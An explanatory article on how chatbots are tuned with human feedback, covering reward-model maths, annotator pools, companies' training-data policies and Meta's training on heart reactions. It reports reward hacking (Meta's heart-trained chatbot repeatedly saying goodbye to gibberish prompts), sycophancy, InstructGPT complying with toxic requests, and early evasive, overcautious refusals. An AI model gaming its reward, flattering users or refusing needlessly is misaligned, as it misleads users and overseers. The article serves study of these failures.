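# Tuning chatbots on user feedback: what reinforcement learning from human feedback optimises and whose judgements count

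## How chatbots are tuned on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that score highly with a second model, which is trained to predict human judgements. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude have all been trained with it. The method suits tasks that are hard to specify but fairly easy to judge. Nobody has a formula for a good explanation of inflation, but most people can say which of two explanations they prefer. The judgements first came from annotators, whom companies pay to compare or grade answers, usually under written guidelines. Companies now also draw on users of the deployed chatbot, whose behaviour may become training data.

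In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used human feedback to train software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the one that looked better. In many of the games, the agents became competitive without access to the score. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models, training them to continue and summarise texts. In 2022 OpenAI used much the same method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

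### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A chatbot begins as a neural network that a developer trains on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. After this pretraining, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token and so, token by token, to every possible answer to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution over answers a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and they also use the word for the chatbot itself. A pretrained policy does not yet work reliably as an assistant. Given a request for a soup recipe, it may produce three more requests for recipes, because web pages often contain lists like that.

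The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts and example answers of the desired kind, then trains the network to make those answers more probable. Human contractors wrote most of the early example answers. According to OpenAI's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), those used for ChatGPT are now "ideal responses written by humans or existing models".

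Training on demonstrations already produces a usable assistant, and some developers could stop there. But demonstrations give the network examples to imitate and little information about which of its own answers are poor. They are also slow to write. Picking the better of two finished answers takes far less time than writing a good one, and people can do it even if they couldn't have written either answer.

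### From comparisons to a reward model

To collect comparisons, the developer samples two or more answers to the same prompt from the fine-tuned model and asks an annotator to rank them. A ranking of four answers counts as six pairwise comparisons. Even a large collection covers only a small fraction of what a chatbot might write, so the developer uses it to train a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgements of answers that nobody has rated. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Some papers call it a preference model.

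Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set it out, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

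The function σ is the logistic curve. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average of this loss over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers and 73 choose A. The total loss is then lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by almost exactly 1, because that gap gives a predicted share of 73% for A.

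Only differences between these scores affect the predictions, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of them. The size of a difference reflects how consistently people chose one answer over the other, not how strongly they preferred it. If nine annotators in ten choose A over B, the fitted gap is about 2.2, whether the nine find A slightly more pleasant or think B would do serious harm. The scores also don't record the tenth annotator's reasons for choosing B. The reward model gives each answer one score, whoever judged it, and pooling many people's choices into that score works much like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many pairwise comparisons it wins.

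### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

The last stage uses the reward model to train the policy. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The best-known algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. The process repeats over a great many prompts, without anyone needing to read the answers.

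That is convenient and also risky. The reward model is only an estimate, and it is least reliable on text unlike the text that annotators compared. A policy free to chase the score would sooner or later find answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking: the measured reward rises without the improvement that it was meant to stand for. The standard precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximises

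E[r] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy, and E[r] is the average reward of answers drawn from π. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a given prompt is the sum over all answers y of π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on answers that π₀ rarely gave. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β makes the penalty weaker and lets training push harder towards high reward. (Many papers use the letter β for the weight on the penalty itself, so that their large β is a small one in this notation.)

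The problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

Each answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(βr), then divided by the constant Z so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, whose rewards differ by 1. At β = 1, tuning multiplies the odds of the better-scoring answer by exp(1), about 2.72, and the split moves from 50/50 to 73/27. At β = 3, the factor is about 20 and the split becomes 95/5. The policy stops short of 100/0 because the last few points of probability would add more penalty than reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, the 95/5 policy scores 0.785 on the whole objective at β = 3, while a policy that always gave the better-scoring answer would score 0.769.

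Optimisation can turn a modest majority preference in the feedback into near-uniform behaviour in the chatbot. With the same numbers, a reward gap of 1 means under the Bradley-Terry model that 73% of judgements went one way and 27% the other. At β = 1 the trained policy happens to reproduce that split. At β = 3 it gives the minority's choice only one time in twenty, although the judgements are the same.

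Starting probabilities matter too. If the favoured answer had started at only 1%, the same reward gap at β = 3 would raise it to about 17%. An answer that starts at zero stays there whatever its reward. In this idealised picture, RLHF reweights the answers the fine-tuned model could already give.

Shapira and colleagues note that PPO approximates the formula when training nears convergence and the network is flexible enough to represent the solution. Developers may stop earlier, and because a network uses the same parameters for all prompts, a change that raises the reward on one question can alter the answers to others. The formula is still the best guide to the direction in which training pushes the model.

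### Best-of-N and direct preference optimisation

A developer with a reward model can use it without any reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, the unchanged policy draws N answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. In the two-answer example, the weaker answer is returned only if every draw produces it. The split is 75/25 for N = 2 and about 94/6 for N = 4, close to the results for β = 1 and β = 3. N controls the split, as β does, but each question takes the user or the company more computing time.

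The one real difference is that best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, so a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 10. According to Shapira and colleagues, if no two answers tie, selection multiplies an answer's probability by exactly N · U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than it does. With N = 16, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about three times as likely as before, and a median answer becomes about two thousand times less likely. Users will therefore often see any trait, good or bad, that the highest-scoring answers share.

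Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution above and reads it backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, then that reward must equal (1/β) · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for all answers to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so the constant drops out:

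P(A preferred to B) = σ( (1/β) · [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))] )

The developer can now fit the policy directly to the recorded comparisons, using the same kind of loss as before. This is simpler and takes less computation than running a reinforcement learning loop. The same people's judgements still count, because their choices define the target. In its basic form, the method learns only from answers already in the collection, whereas the reinforcement learning loop keeps scoring new ones.

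### Annotators, reactions and behaviour

The mathematics is the same wherever the judgements come from, but what they mean depends on their source. An annotator follows the company's guidelines, which may include instructions to check facts or mark down rude answers. The company can correct these guidelines when the results look wrong. But the annotator is judging an answer to somebody else's question and will never act on it.

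Users know what they wanted, while annotators have to guess. Some users rate answers directly, by giving a thumbs up or down or by choosing between two answers shown side by side. They do this without guidelines, and the ratings come only from people who take the trouble to give them. A thumbs up or down rates a single answer, so a developer would typically train a model to predict the probability of a thumbs up instead of fitting a Bradley-Terry model to pairs of answers. Users who ask a question because they do not know the answer will also find it hard to notice when a fluent reply is false.

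Behaviour is the most plentiful source of feedback and the hardest to interpret. A company can record whether someone sends another message, or comes back the next day, without asking them anything. Another message may mean that the answer was interesting, or equally that it failed and the user is trying again. When a company treats such a record as a user signal, taking it as evidence of satisfaction, it is deciding what the behaviour means.

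Users' judgements can also shape a chatbot without entering the reward. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives a candidate model to a small number of randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old version. The measures in 2025 included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A company that keeps the candidates that do well on these measures is selecting for high scores on them, much as best-of-N selects among answers.

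Human feedback is now one of several inputs to tuning. In the same post, OpenAI described reinforcement learning on reward signals from a variety of sources, based on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Programs can score some answers, using unit tests for code and proof checkers for mathematics. Developers also have language models grade answers against written rules, a practice Anthropic publicised in 2022 as Constitutional AI.

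How a company weights these signals can matter as much as what they contain. For example, a correct but blunt answer might earn 1 point from a correctness check and 0 from a model of user approval, while a pleasing but wrong answer earns the reverse. In a weighted sum, the correct answer scores higher only if correctness has the larger weight, and optimisation then makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more common. OpenAI gave no weights in its post, so outsiders cannot tell how much any one group's judgement counted.

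The kind of reward also affects where to look for the cause when a model goes wrong. Shapira and colleagues argue that if an automatic check favours bad answers, somebody specified it badly. But a reward model that favours bad answers may accurately reflect what the raters preferred.

### How conversations become training data

A user's conversation can supply a prompt for which the developer samples new answers, an example to imitate, or an answer with a rating attached. According to the October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers read a subset of chats, assess whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later replies. In this process the reviewer, rather than the user, judges the reply to the situation the user provided. Most of the companies' other wording permits training on conversations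 without specifying the stage, so it does not show that the user's satisfaction was used as a reward.

Personal accounts usually share data for model training by default. OpenAI's help page *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* confirms that data sharing is on by default for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans. Users can turn it off using the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. Google's corresponding setting, Keep Activity, is on by default for Gemini users aged 18 or over.

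Anthropic moved to this kind of training in 2025. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing Claude users had until 8 October 2025 to allow or refuse the use of their chats, and after that they had to choose before they could continue. The company keeps data for five years if users agree and for 30 days if they refuse. It presents this as a free choice, and its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* repeated in July 2026 that users control the setting. But Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reported that the training option was already switched on in the sign-up screen, so new users who click straight through agree to it.

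Meta gives users less clear control over whether their interactions are used in training. Its transparency page lists people's interactions with its AI features among the data it regularly adds to training, and says labels may include human ratings, but doesn't describe a setting to opt out. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025), written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, examines Meta's revised privacy policy. The interactions Meta collects include prompts, replies and feedback, which it uses for purposes including advertising and AI development. Meta has offered a form for people to object to having their AI interactions used in training, but it is unclear whether people in every country can use it.

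Opting out mostly affects future training. Once a ChatGPT user switches training off, OpenAI leaves new conversations out. Anthropic also stops using stored chats in future training runs, but *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting* explains that this does not change models already trained on them. If Google's reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. For a single sensitive conversation, a temporary chat in ChatGPT or Gemini, or an incognito chat in Claude, is the simpler protection, since all three companies exclude these from ordinary model training.

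Feedback is the large exception to training opt-outs. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out gives a thumbs up or down, the company may still train on the entire conversation. Google treats feedback similarly when Keep Activity is off, and collects up to the last 24 hours of chats as context. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company can store the whole related conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's identity, and may train on it. Users who give feedback on one bad sentence may not realise how much text they are sharing. Anthropic may also use chats that its safety systems flag to train models that detect misuse, whatever the user's setting.

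Business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu, or from its programming interface (API), unless the customer opts in. Anthropic has the same rule for its commercial products, but the commercial version of its *Is my data used for model training?* makes an exception for feedback that users send. Google is stricter with Workspace, its office software for organisations. It does not train generative models on customers' prompts without permission, and it does not train the models behind Workspace's AI features on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. According to Meta's developer guide, *Models*, Meta does not train on prompts and answers from the standard tier of its API, but its "contributor" tier offers the same model at a large discount to customers who let Meta train on theirs.

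These rules skew user feedback towards people with personal accounts who kept the default settings or chose to press a button. A hospital or law firm with a business contract contributes little, however much its staff use the product. Only the account holder can change the settings, so a sister or landlord whom a user describes in a chat cannot use them to opt out. Naidu points out that Meta's policy expressly covers what users tell its AI about other people.

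## InstructGPT and its forty contractors

With InstructGPT, OpenAI used human feedback for more than single tasks such as summarising. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company tuned its language model GPT-3 to handle whatever customers typed into a commercial system. This work set the pattern for ChatGPT.

Only about 40 contractors supplied the judgements. They wrote demonstrations for roughly 13,000 training prompts and ranked answers to about 33,000, comparing four to nine answers at a time. The reinforcement learning stage then used 31,000 customer prompts.

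### Hiring and instructions

OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of 7. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement and a grade of 6. These criteria favoured people who already judged much as the researchers did. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team with a broad range of knowledge but could not legally hire by demographic group.

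Only 19 contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, none was over 64, and 17 had a university degree. Men and women were about equally represented. The prompts were at least 96% English.

Annotators had to work out what a customer wanted and judge which answer best met that need, skipping prompts that were too unclear. Researchers answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room and revised the written instructions as the project went on. While producing training data, annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most tasks, an important change for interpreting the results. The evaluation guidelines suggested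 that, in borderline cases, annotators ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

Because of this training priority, InstructGPT usually followed instructions, even if the result could hurt somebody. When a prompt asked for toxic text, it produced more of it than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues call this compliance perhaps the model's greatest limitation.

### A small model preferred to a large one

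Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. InstructGPT's answers also contained made-up information less often (21% of the time, against 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias. Tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, so human feedback improved answers for OpenAI's customers with far less computation than a bigger model would have needed.

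The people who evaluated InstructGPT had also trained it, which could have biased their judgements in its favour. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and had no part in training. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first.

The researchers also split the training annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group they had not seen, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. This is good evidence that InstructGPT did not simply reflect the quirks of forty individuals, but much weaker evidence about the public, because all the annotators came through the same two vendors and worked for the same client.

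Annotators often disagreed. Two members of the training group who judged the same pair of answers agreed 72.6% of the time, while two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If annotators had split the same way on every pair, about 84% would have favoured one answer and 16% the other, but some pairs must have been easy and others close to even. The training data mostly can't show which, because OpenAI kept costs down by having a single contractor label most comparisons. The held-out annotators agreed slightly more often, 77.3% of the time. Neither figure measures agreement between the two groups.

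### Whom the model was aligned to

Ouyang and colleagues devote a section of their paper to whose preferences they had used. They claim to have captured only "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", not human values in general. That group starts with the annotators, who wrote the demonstrations and made the choices. But the annotators were paid to follow instructions, so the model also took on the preferences of the researchers and, through them, OpenAI's. The researchers decided what counted as a good answer, wrote that down, and settled the edge cases.

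Customers' prompts determined the tasks the model was trained on, though customers did not rate anything themselves. Most of them were developers and businesses, and a business may want something its own users do not. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform. The annotators saw only the prompt and could not tell what the answer was for. The customers were also not a cross-section of the people who might use a language model. For most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist, and the first people on it were its own employees.

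That leaves out most of the people with a stake in the result. Ouyang and colleagues name the end users of customers' products, the many potential users who were not yet customers, and the wider population that language models may affect directly or indirectly, including people who neither write the prompt nor rate the answer. The paper suggests two approaches that InstructGPT did not use. One is to train models that different groups could adapt to their own values, though the paper concedes that such models could still affect everyone else. The other is to give more weight to members of a minority when a text concerns them.

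### Anthropic's crowdworkers and weekly updates

OpenAI's annotators mostly judged answers to other people's questions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's annotators held the conversations themselves. A crowdworker wrote a message on any subject, saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate task, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

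This brought the annotator closer to the position of a user. But someone paid to think of requests may not need the answers. Meta later justified training on users' own reactions partly by arguing that annotators misrepresent users.

Anthropic recruited workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and also through Upwork. Early on, about 20 people produced some 80% of the data. The researchers read workers' conversations to decide whom to keep, expecting that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also judge well. They chose a group of around 30 and kept a larger pool who mainly tried to provoke harmful replies.

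Of the 115 people in the larger pool who answered a survey, 82% were white and one was Hispanic, in a country where nearly one person in five is Hispanic. In the select group, 19 of the 28 who answered were white and 25 were under 45.

The main novelty was the timing. The first comparisons contained few really good answers, so the reward model was a poor guide to them. Anthropic dealt with this by repeating the whole process about once a week for roughly five weeks:

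1. Train the best policy available and let crowdworkers chat with it.
2. Add their new comparisons to the existing ones.
3. Train a new reward model on the combined data, then a new policy, and put that policy in front of the crowdworkers.

The answers being compared improved with each round, at least by the reward model's own scoring, and the choices between them became harder to predict. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices in the earliest data and 67% in the data from the weekly rounds.

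To check that the gain did not come merely from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons, about 44,000 each. One set contained only early data, and the other mixed early and later data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Because crowdworkers were the judges throughout, the experiment shows that fresh feedback produced a model this pool of people liked better. A company that retrains on signals from its users runs a similar loop, but with far more people, who receive no instructions.

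### Backgrounds and working conditions

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators' identity, beliefs, culture and personal history may affect some of their labels. A reward model trained on those labels could plausibly inherit the annotators' outlook, but this is harder to show, and research on finished reward models gives only indirect evidence.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven publicly available reward models on questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population answering the survey. Elle then measured how closely these percentages matched the real answers of 60 demographic groups. The overall closeness of the match depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was fairly similar across all seven, with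 an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical orders). On average, the models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less closely.

This would be surprising if reward models simply copied annotators like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, most of whom had degrees. However, the seven models had other training data, and they agreed less about the order of education groups (0.42) than about income groups (0.91). Elle did not trace the pattern to the annotators, and it could equally come from the pretraining of the underlying language models. Bai and colleagues similarly found that the gender biases of their tuned models correlated very strongly with those of the models they had started from. The pattern was also hard to change with a prompt. When Elle asked the reward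 models to answer as a member of a particular group, their match with that group barely changed and often got worse. Most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may differ.

Other evidence suggests that demographic differences can be small. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people read everyday scenarios and chose the preferable of two actions, giving about 23,000 judgements. People in all the recorded demographic groups chose the action that expressed a given trait at similar rates. This is evidence against the idea that background always matters, though groups with similar averages can still disagree about particular scenarios. Choosing between two actions is also a different task from judging a chatbot's answer on a contested political question.

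Screening annotators for consistency, as OpenAI did, may change the verdicts as well as clean up the data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from the data and found that the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, whereas removing random noise would mostly have sharpened the existing verdicts.

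There is less evidence on working conditions. Anthropic says it tried to pay well above California's minimum wage, but the Mechanical Turk workers who supplied about 80% of the data were paid by the task, which encouraged quick conversations. At OpenAI, 17 of the 19 contractors who answered a satisfaction survey thought the pay was fair, while six found the work repetitive. None of this shows whether speed or boredom altered their choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a plausible hypothesis to test, that conditions change an annotator's state over a sustained period, and that the recorded choice then reflects that state instead of a stable judgement of quality.

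### Guidelines or raters

One could object that if companies write detailed guidelines and annotators follow them, it should make little difference who the annotators are.

How much this matters depends on what annotators are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles: annotators can extend the designers' own judgement, supply evidence, or exercise authority over how the system behaves. If they are extending the designers' judgement, their personal outlook is a source of error that good guidelines should suppress, whereas if they are exercising authority, it is the reason for asking them. OpenAI's screening for agreement with its researchers fits the first role best. Anthropic gave its crowdworkers more freedom, hoping for a "wisdom of the crowd", but did not let them decide how a deployed assistant should behave.

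The InstructGPT results offer the objection some support. New, unscreened annotators reached much the same overall verdict as the original team. The instructions given to annotators also seem to have affected the model's answers. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they told annotators to reward humility about what can be known, which led annotators to favour hedged answers and the reward model to score such answers higher.

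Anthropic's experience shows the limits of instructions. Its guidelines told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, and the detailed version warned that the model often invented web addresses. Crowdworkers still often preferred replies with links that did not work, even though a link takes only a few seconds to check. Many false statements take far longer. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other more often, but the two projects differed in too many ways to attribute the difference to OpenAI's tighter guidelines.

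Sometimes the two influences are hard to separate. Early versions of Anthropic's assistant recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame the task design: because crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply, the data showed the model what to avoid but not how to respond thoughtfully to a harmful request, so a flat refusal scored well. The follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI*, gives a compatible explanation, that crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

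A proper test would have several groups of people compare the same answers under several sets of guidelines, then train a model on each combination of group and guidelines. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did this, and Ouyang and colleagues say the exact effect of different instructions needs more study. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) asserts that annotators' own perspectives will inevitably come through whatever the instructions, but it does not measure this. The existing evidence suggests that guidelines have the most influence where they are specific and easy to follow, and that elsewhere annotators rely on their own judgement or on how an answer looks.

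Even if guidelines decided everything, the power to define a good answer would lie with the researchers who wrote them, a smaller group than the forty contractors and all at one company. Bai and colleagues say that researchers alone should not decide how deployed AI behaves. They suggest that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could create the comparisons instead, and give a wider range of people a say in how it does so.

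## Meta AI's heart reactions as a training reward

Meta tried to infer what makes a good answer from users' reactions, rather than leave the definition to its researchers or hand the comparisons to an independent organisation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, to write replies that users would be likely to mark with a heart, then tested those versions on the public.

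Han and colleagues object that annotators in ordinary RLHF apply rules written by researchers, so they represent the researchers more than the people who use the product. Meta AI had almost a billion monthly users by April 2025 (Meta, 2025), and Han and colleagues argue that real users have goals, circumstances and values that annotators often don't share. They use heart reactions instead as a practical stand-in for satisfaction, but do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself.

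A user who leaves a heart is always judging a reply to their own message. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, John Schulman, who led the development of PPO, said that sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery beyond what accuracy warrants, probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. These two roles were mostly separate for InstructGPT.

### Why the heart

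Meta could have used other signals, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, whether the user continued the conversation, the tone of their next message, or whether they returned the following day. Han and colleagues admit that the choice of signal often begins with "vibes". They wanted one that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction.

To check the link, the researchers compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active between days 8 and 14. Their logistic regression controlled for several other factors, including how many prompts each user sent on the first day. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's heart ratio went with 8% higher odds of still being active (an odds ratio of 1.08). For thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher (1.05), and for thumbs down, they were 7% lower (0.93).

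These effects are modest. If half of new users normally stay, 8% higher odds means that 51.9% do. Ten percentage points is also a very large difference for a reaction that appears on about one message in a thousand. The regression can't separate liking the replies from liking the product, since someone keen on Meta AI from the start would probably both press more hearts and come back. Hearts help predict which users will return, but Han and colleagues don't report any A/B test result showing whether a chatbot that earns more hearts brings more people back.

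Meta had rewarded emoji reactions before. In Facebook's feed ranking, "love", "angry" and other reactions once counted as much as five ordinary likes each (Nieman Lab, 2021), and the posts promoted this way were likely to contain misinformation, spam or clickbait. Using reactions as a training reward changes what the chatbot writes, while feed ranking can only promote posts that already exist.

### A million examples

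Users leave a heart by holding a finger on a reply and picking the emoji. A random sample of a million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so the team assembled a million examples in which 100,000 replies had one. At the usual rate, it takes around 100 million messages to get that many hearts.

Each example contained a reply, the prompt before it, up to ten turns of earlier conversation and a label s, which was 1 for a heart and 0 for none. Starting from the smallest Llama 3, one of Meta's own language models, the team trained a classifier to predict p, the chance of a heart, by minimising

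loss = −[s · log p + (1 − s) · log(1 − p)]

Raising hearts to 10% of the data inflates the predictions, so a reply with a true one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a heart would score about 10%. This does little harm because training mainly uses the scores to rank replies.

The zeros are harder to interpret. A user may have found the reply useless, found it perfect and closed the app, or never discovered the heart menu, and all three cases produce the same label.

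On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model achieved an AUROC of 0.85, meaning it would rank a random reply with a heart above a random reply without one 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the kind of conversation, since people give hearts much more freely in some than in others. Han and colleagues tested whether feedback on unconnected conversations can teach a model to choose between two replies to the same prompt. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and trained a classifier on those single answers. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than a reward model trained on the full pairs. But this was an easier task than learning from hearts, because every label came from a direct comparison of two answers.

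The reward model could also predict how whole versions of the chatbot would perform in live tests. For ten earlier versions, none of which Meta had trained directly on hearts, the average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions. Meta can therefore use the score to identify a new version that would earn fewer hearts. The score is less reliable as a training target because of the risk of reward hacking.

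### Three rewards

The team added the heart reward to two traditional ones. One reward model predicted which answers annotators would find more helpful, and another penalised unsafe answers, also based on annotators' judgements. The team trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. The heart weight was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" version.

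For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Each reward had its own prompts. Safety prompts, for example, were attempts to provoke harmful answers, while heart prompts came from ordinary use of Meta AI. On this description, replies to a heart prompt were scored only by the heart reward. The helpfulness and safety rewards could affect them only indirectly, because training on the other prompts changed the same model.

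### More hearts, less helpfulness

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. The table combines the live results with the team's offline tests of helpfulness and safety.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Relative change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% confidence interval for the change | – | +0.7% to +18.7% | +18.7% to +37.4% |
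| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is a rise from 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million messages. Users were randomly assigned to versions, so this is good evidence that the new training caused the extra 280. It does not show that users were 28% happier or that answers were 28% better. More than 99.8% of messages received no heart under any version, and the heart rate doesn't measure what users thought of those messages. The increase could also have come from many people pressing the heart once or from a few pressing it more often.

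Meta also counted hearts per message, so a chatbot can raise its heart rate by ending conversations sooner. If a ten-message chat with one heart at the end shrinks to eight messages and still gets that heart, the rate rises by 25%.

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Meta randomised users, but its formula treats every prompt as an independent trial, and one person may send dozens. According to *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023), this practice understates the variance. The moderate version's interval would include zero if the standard error were 8% larger. For the aggressive version, the standard error would have to be about three times as large.

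Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because helpfulness was measured in Bradley-Terry scores, where only the differences between scores matter. The differences of 0.07 and 0.25 points imply, very roughly, that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer 52% and 56% of the time. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions, and tripling the weight on hearts did not raise them further. The paper's summary that hearts rose "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" is therefore too favourable.

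Most visibly, replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while their average length hardly changed. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one published example, a user says that the day is going badly. The baseline reply sympathises and ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply that scored higher on hearts adds that tough times are temporary and offers a list of resources, but it does not end with a question, so while it may be more comforting, it does less to invite the user to talk.

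### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

Users often give a heart as they leave a pleasant conversation, so hearts collect on last messages, which tend to contain goodbyes. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The goodbye followed the pleasant conversation rather than causing it, but the reward model learned only that goodbyes and hearts go together. When one of the four candidate replies signed off warmly, it had a better chance of being chosen, and training then made warm sign-offs more likely on later prompts.

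In the aggressive version, this became reward hacking. When a user typed gibberish, the chatbot said bye and wished them a fantastic day, then said much the same on every later turn. Han and colleagues found these goodbyes most common when the prompt was unclear.

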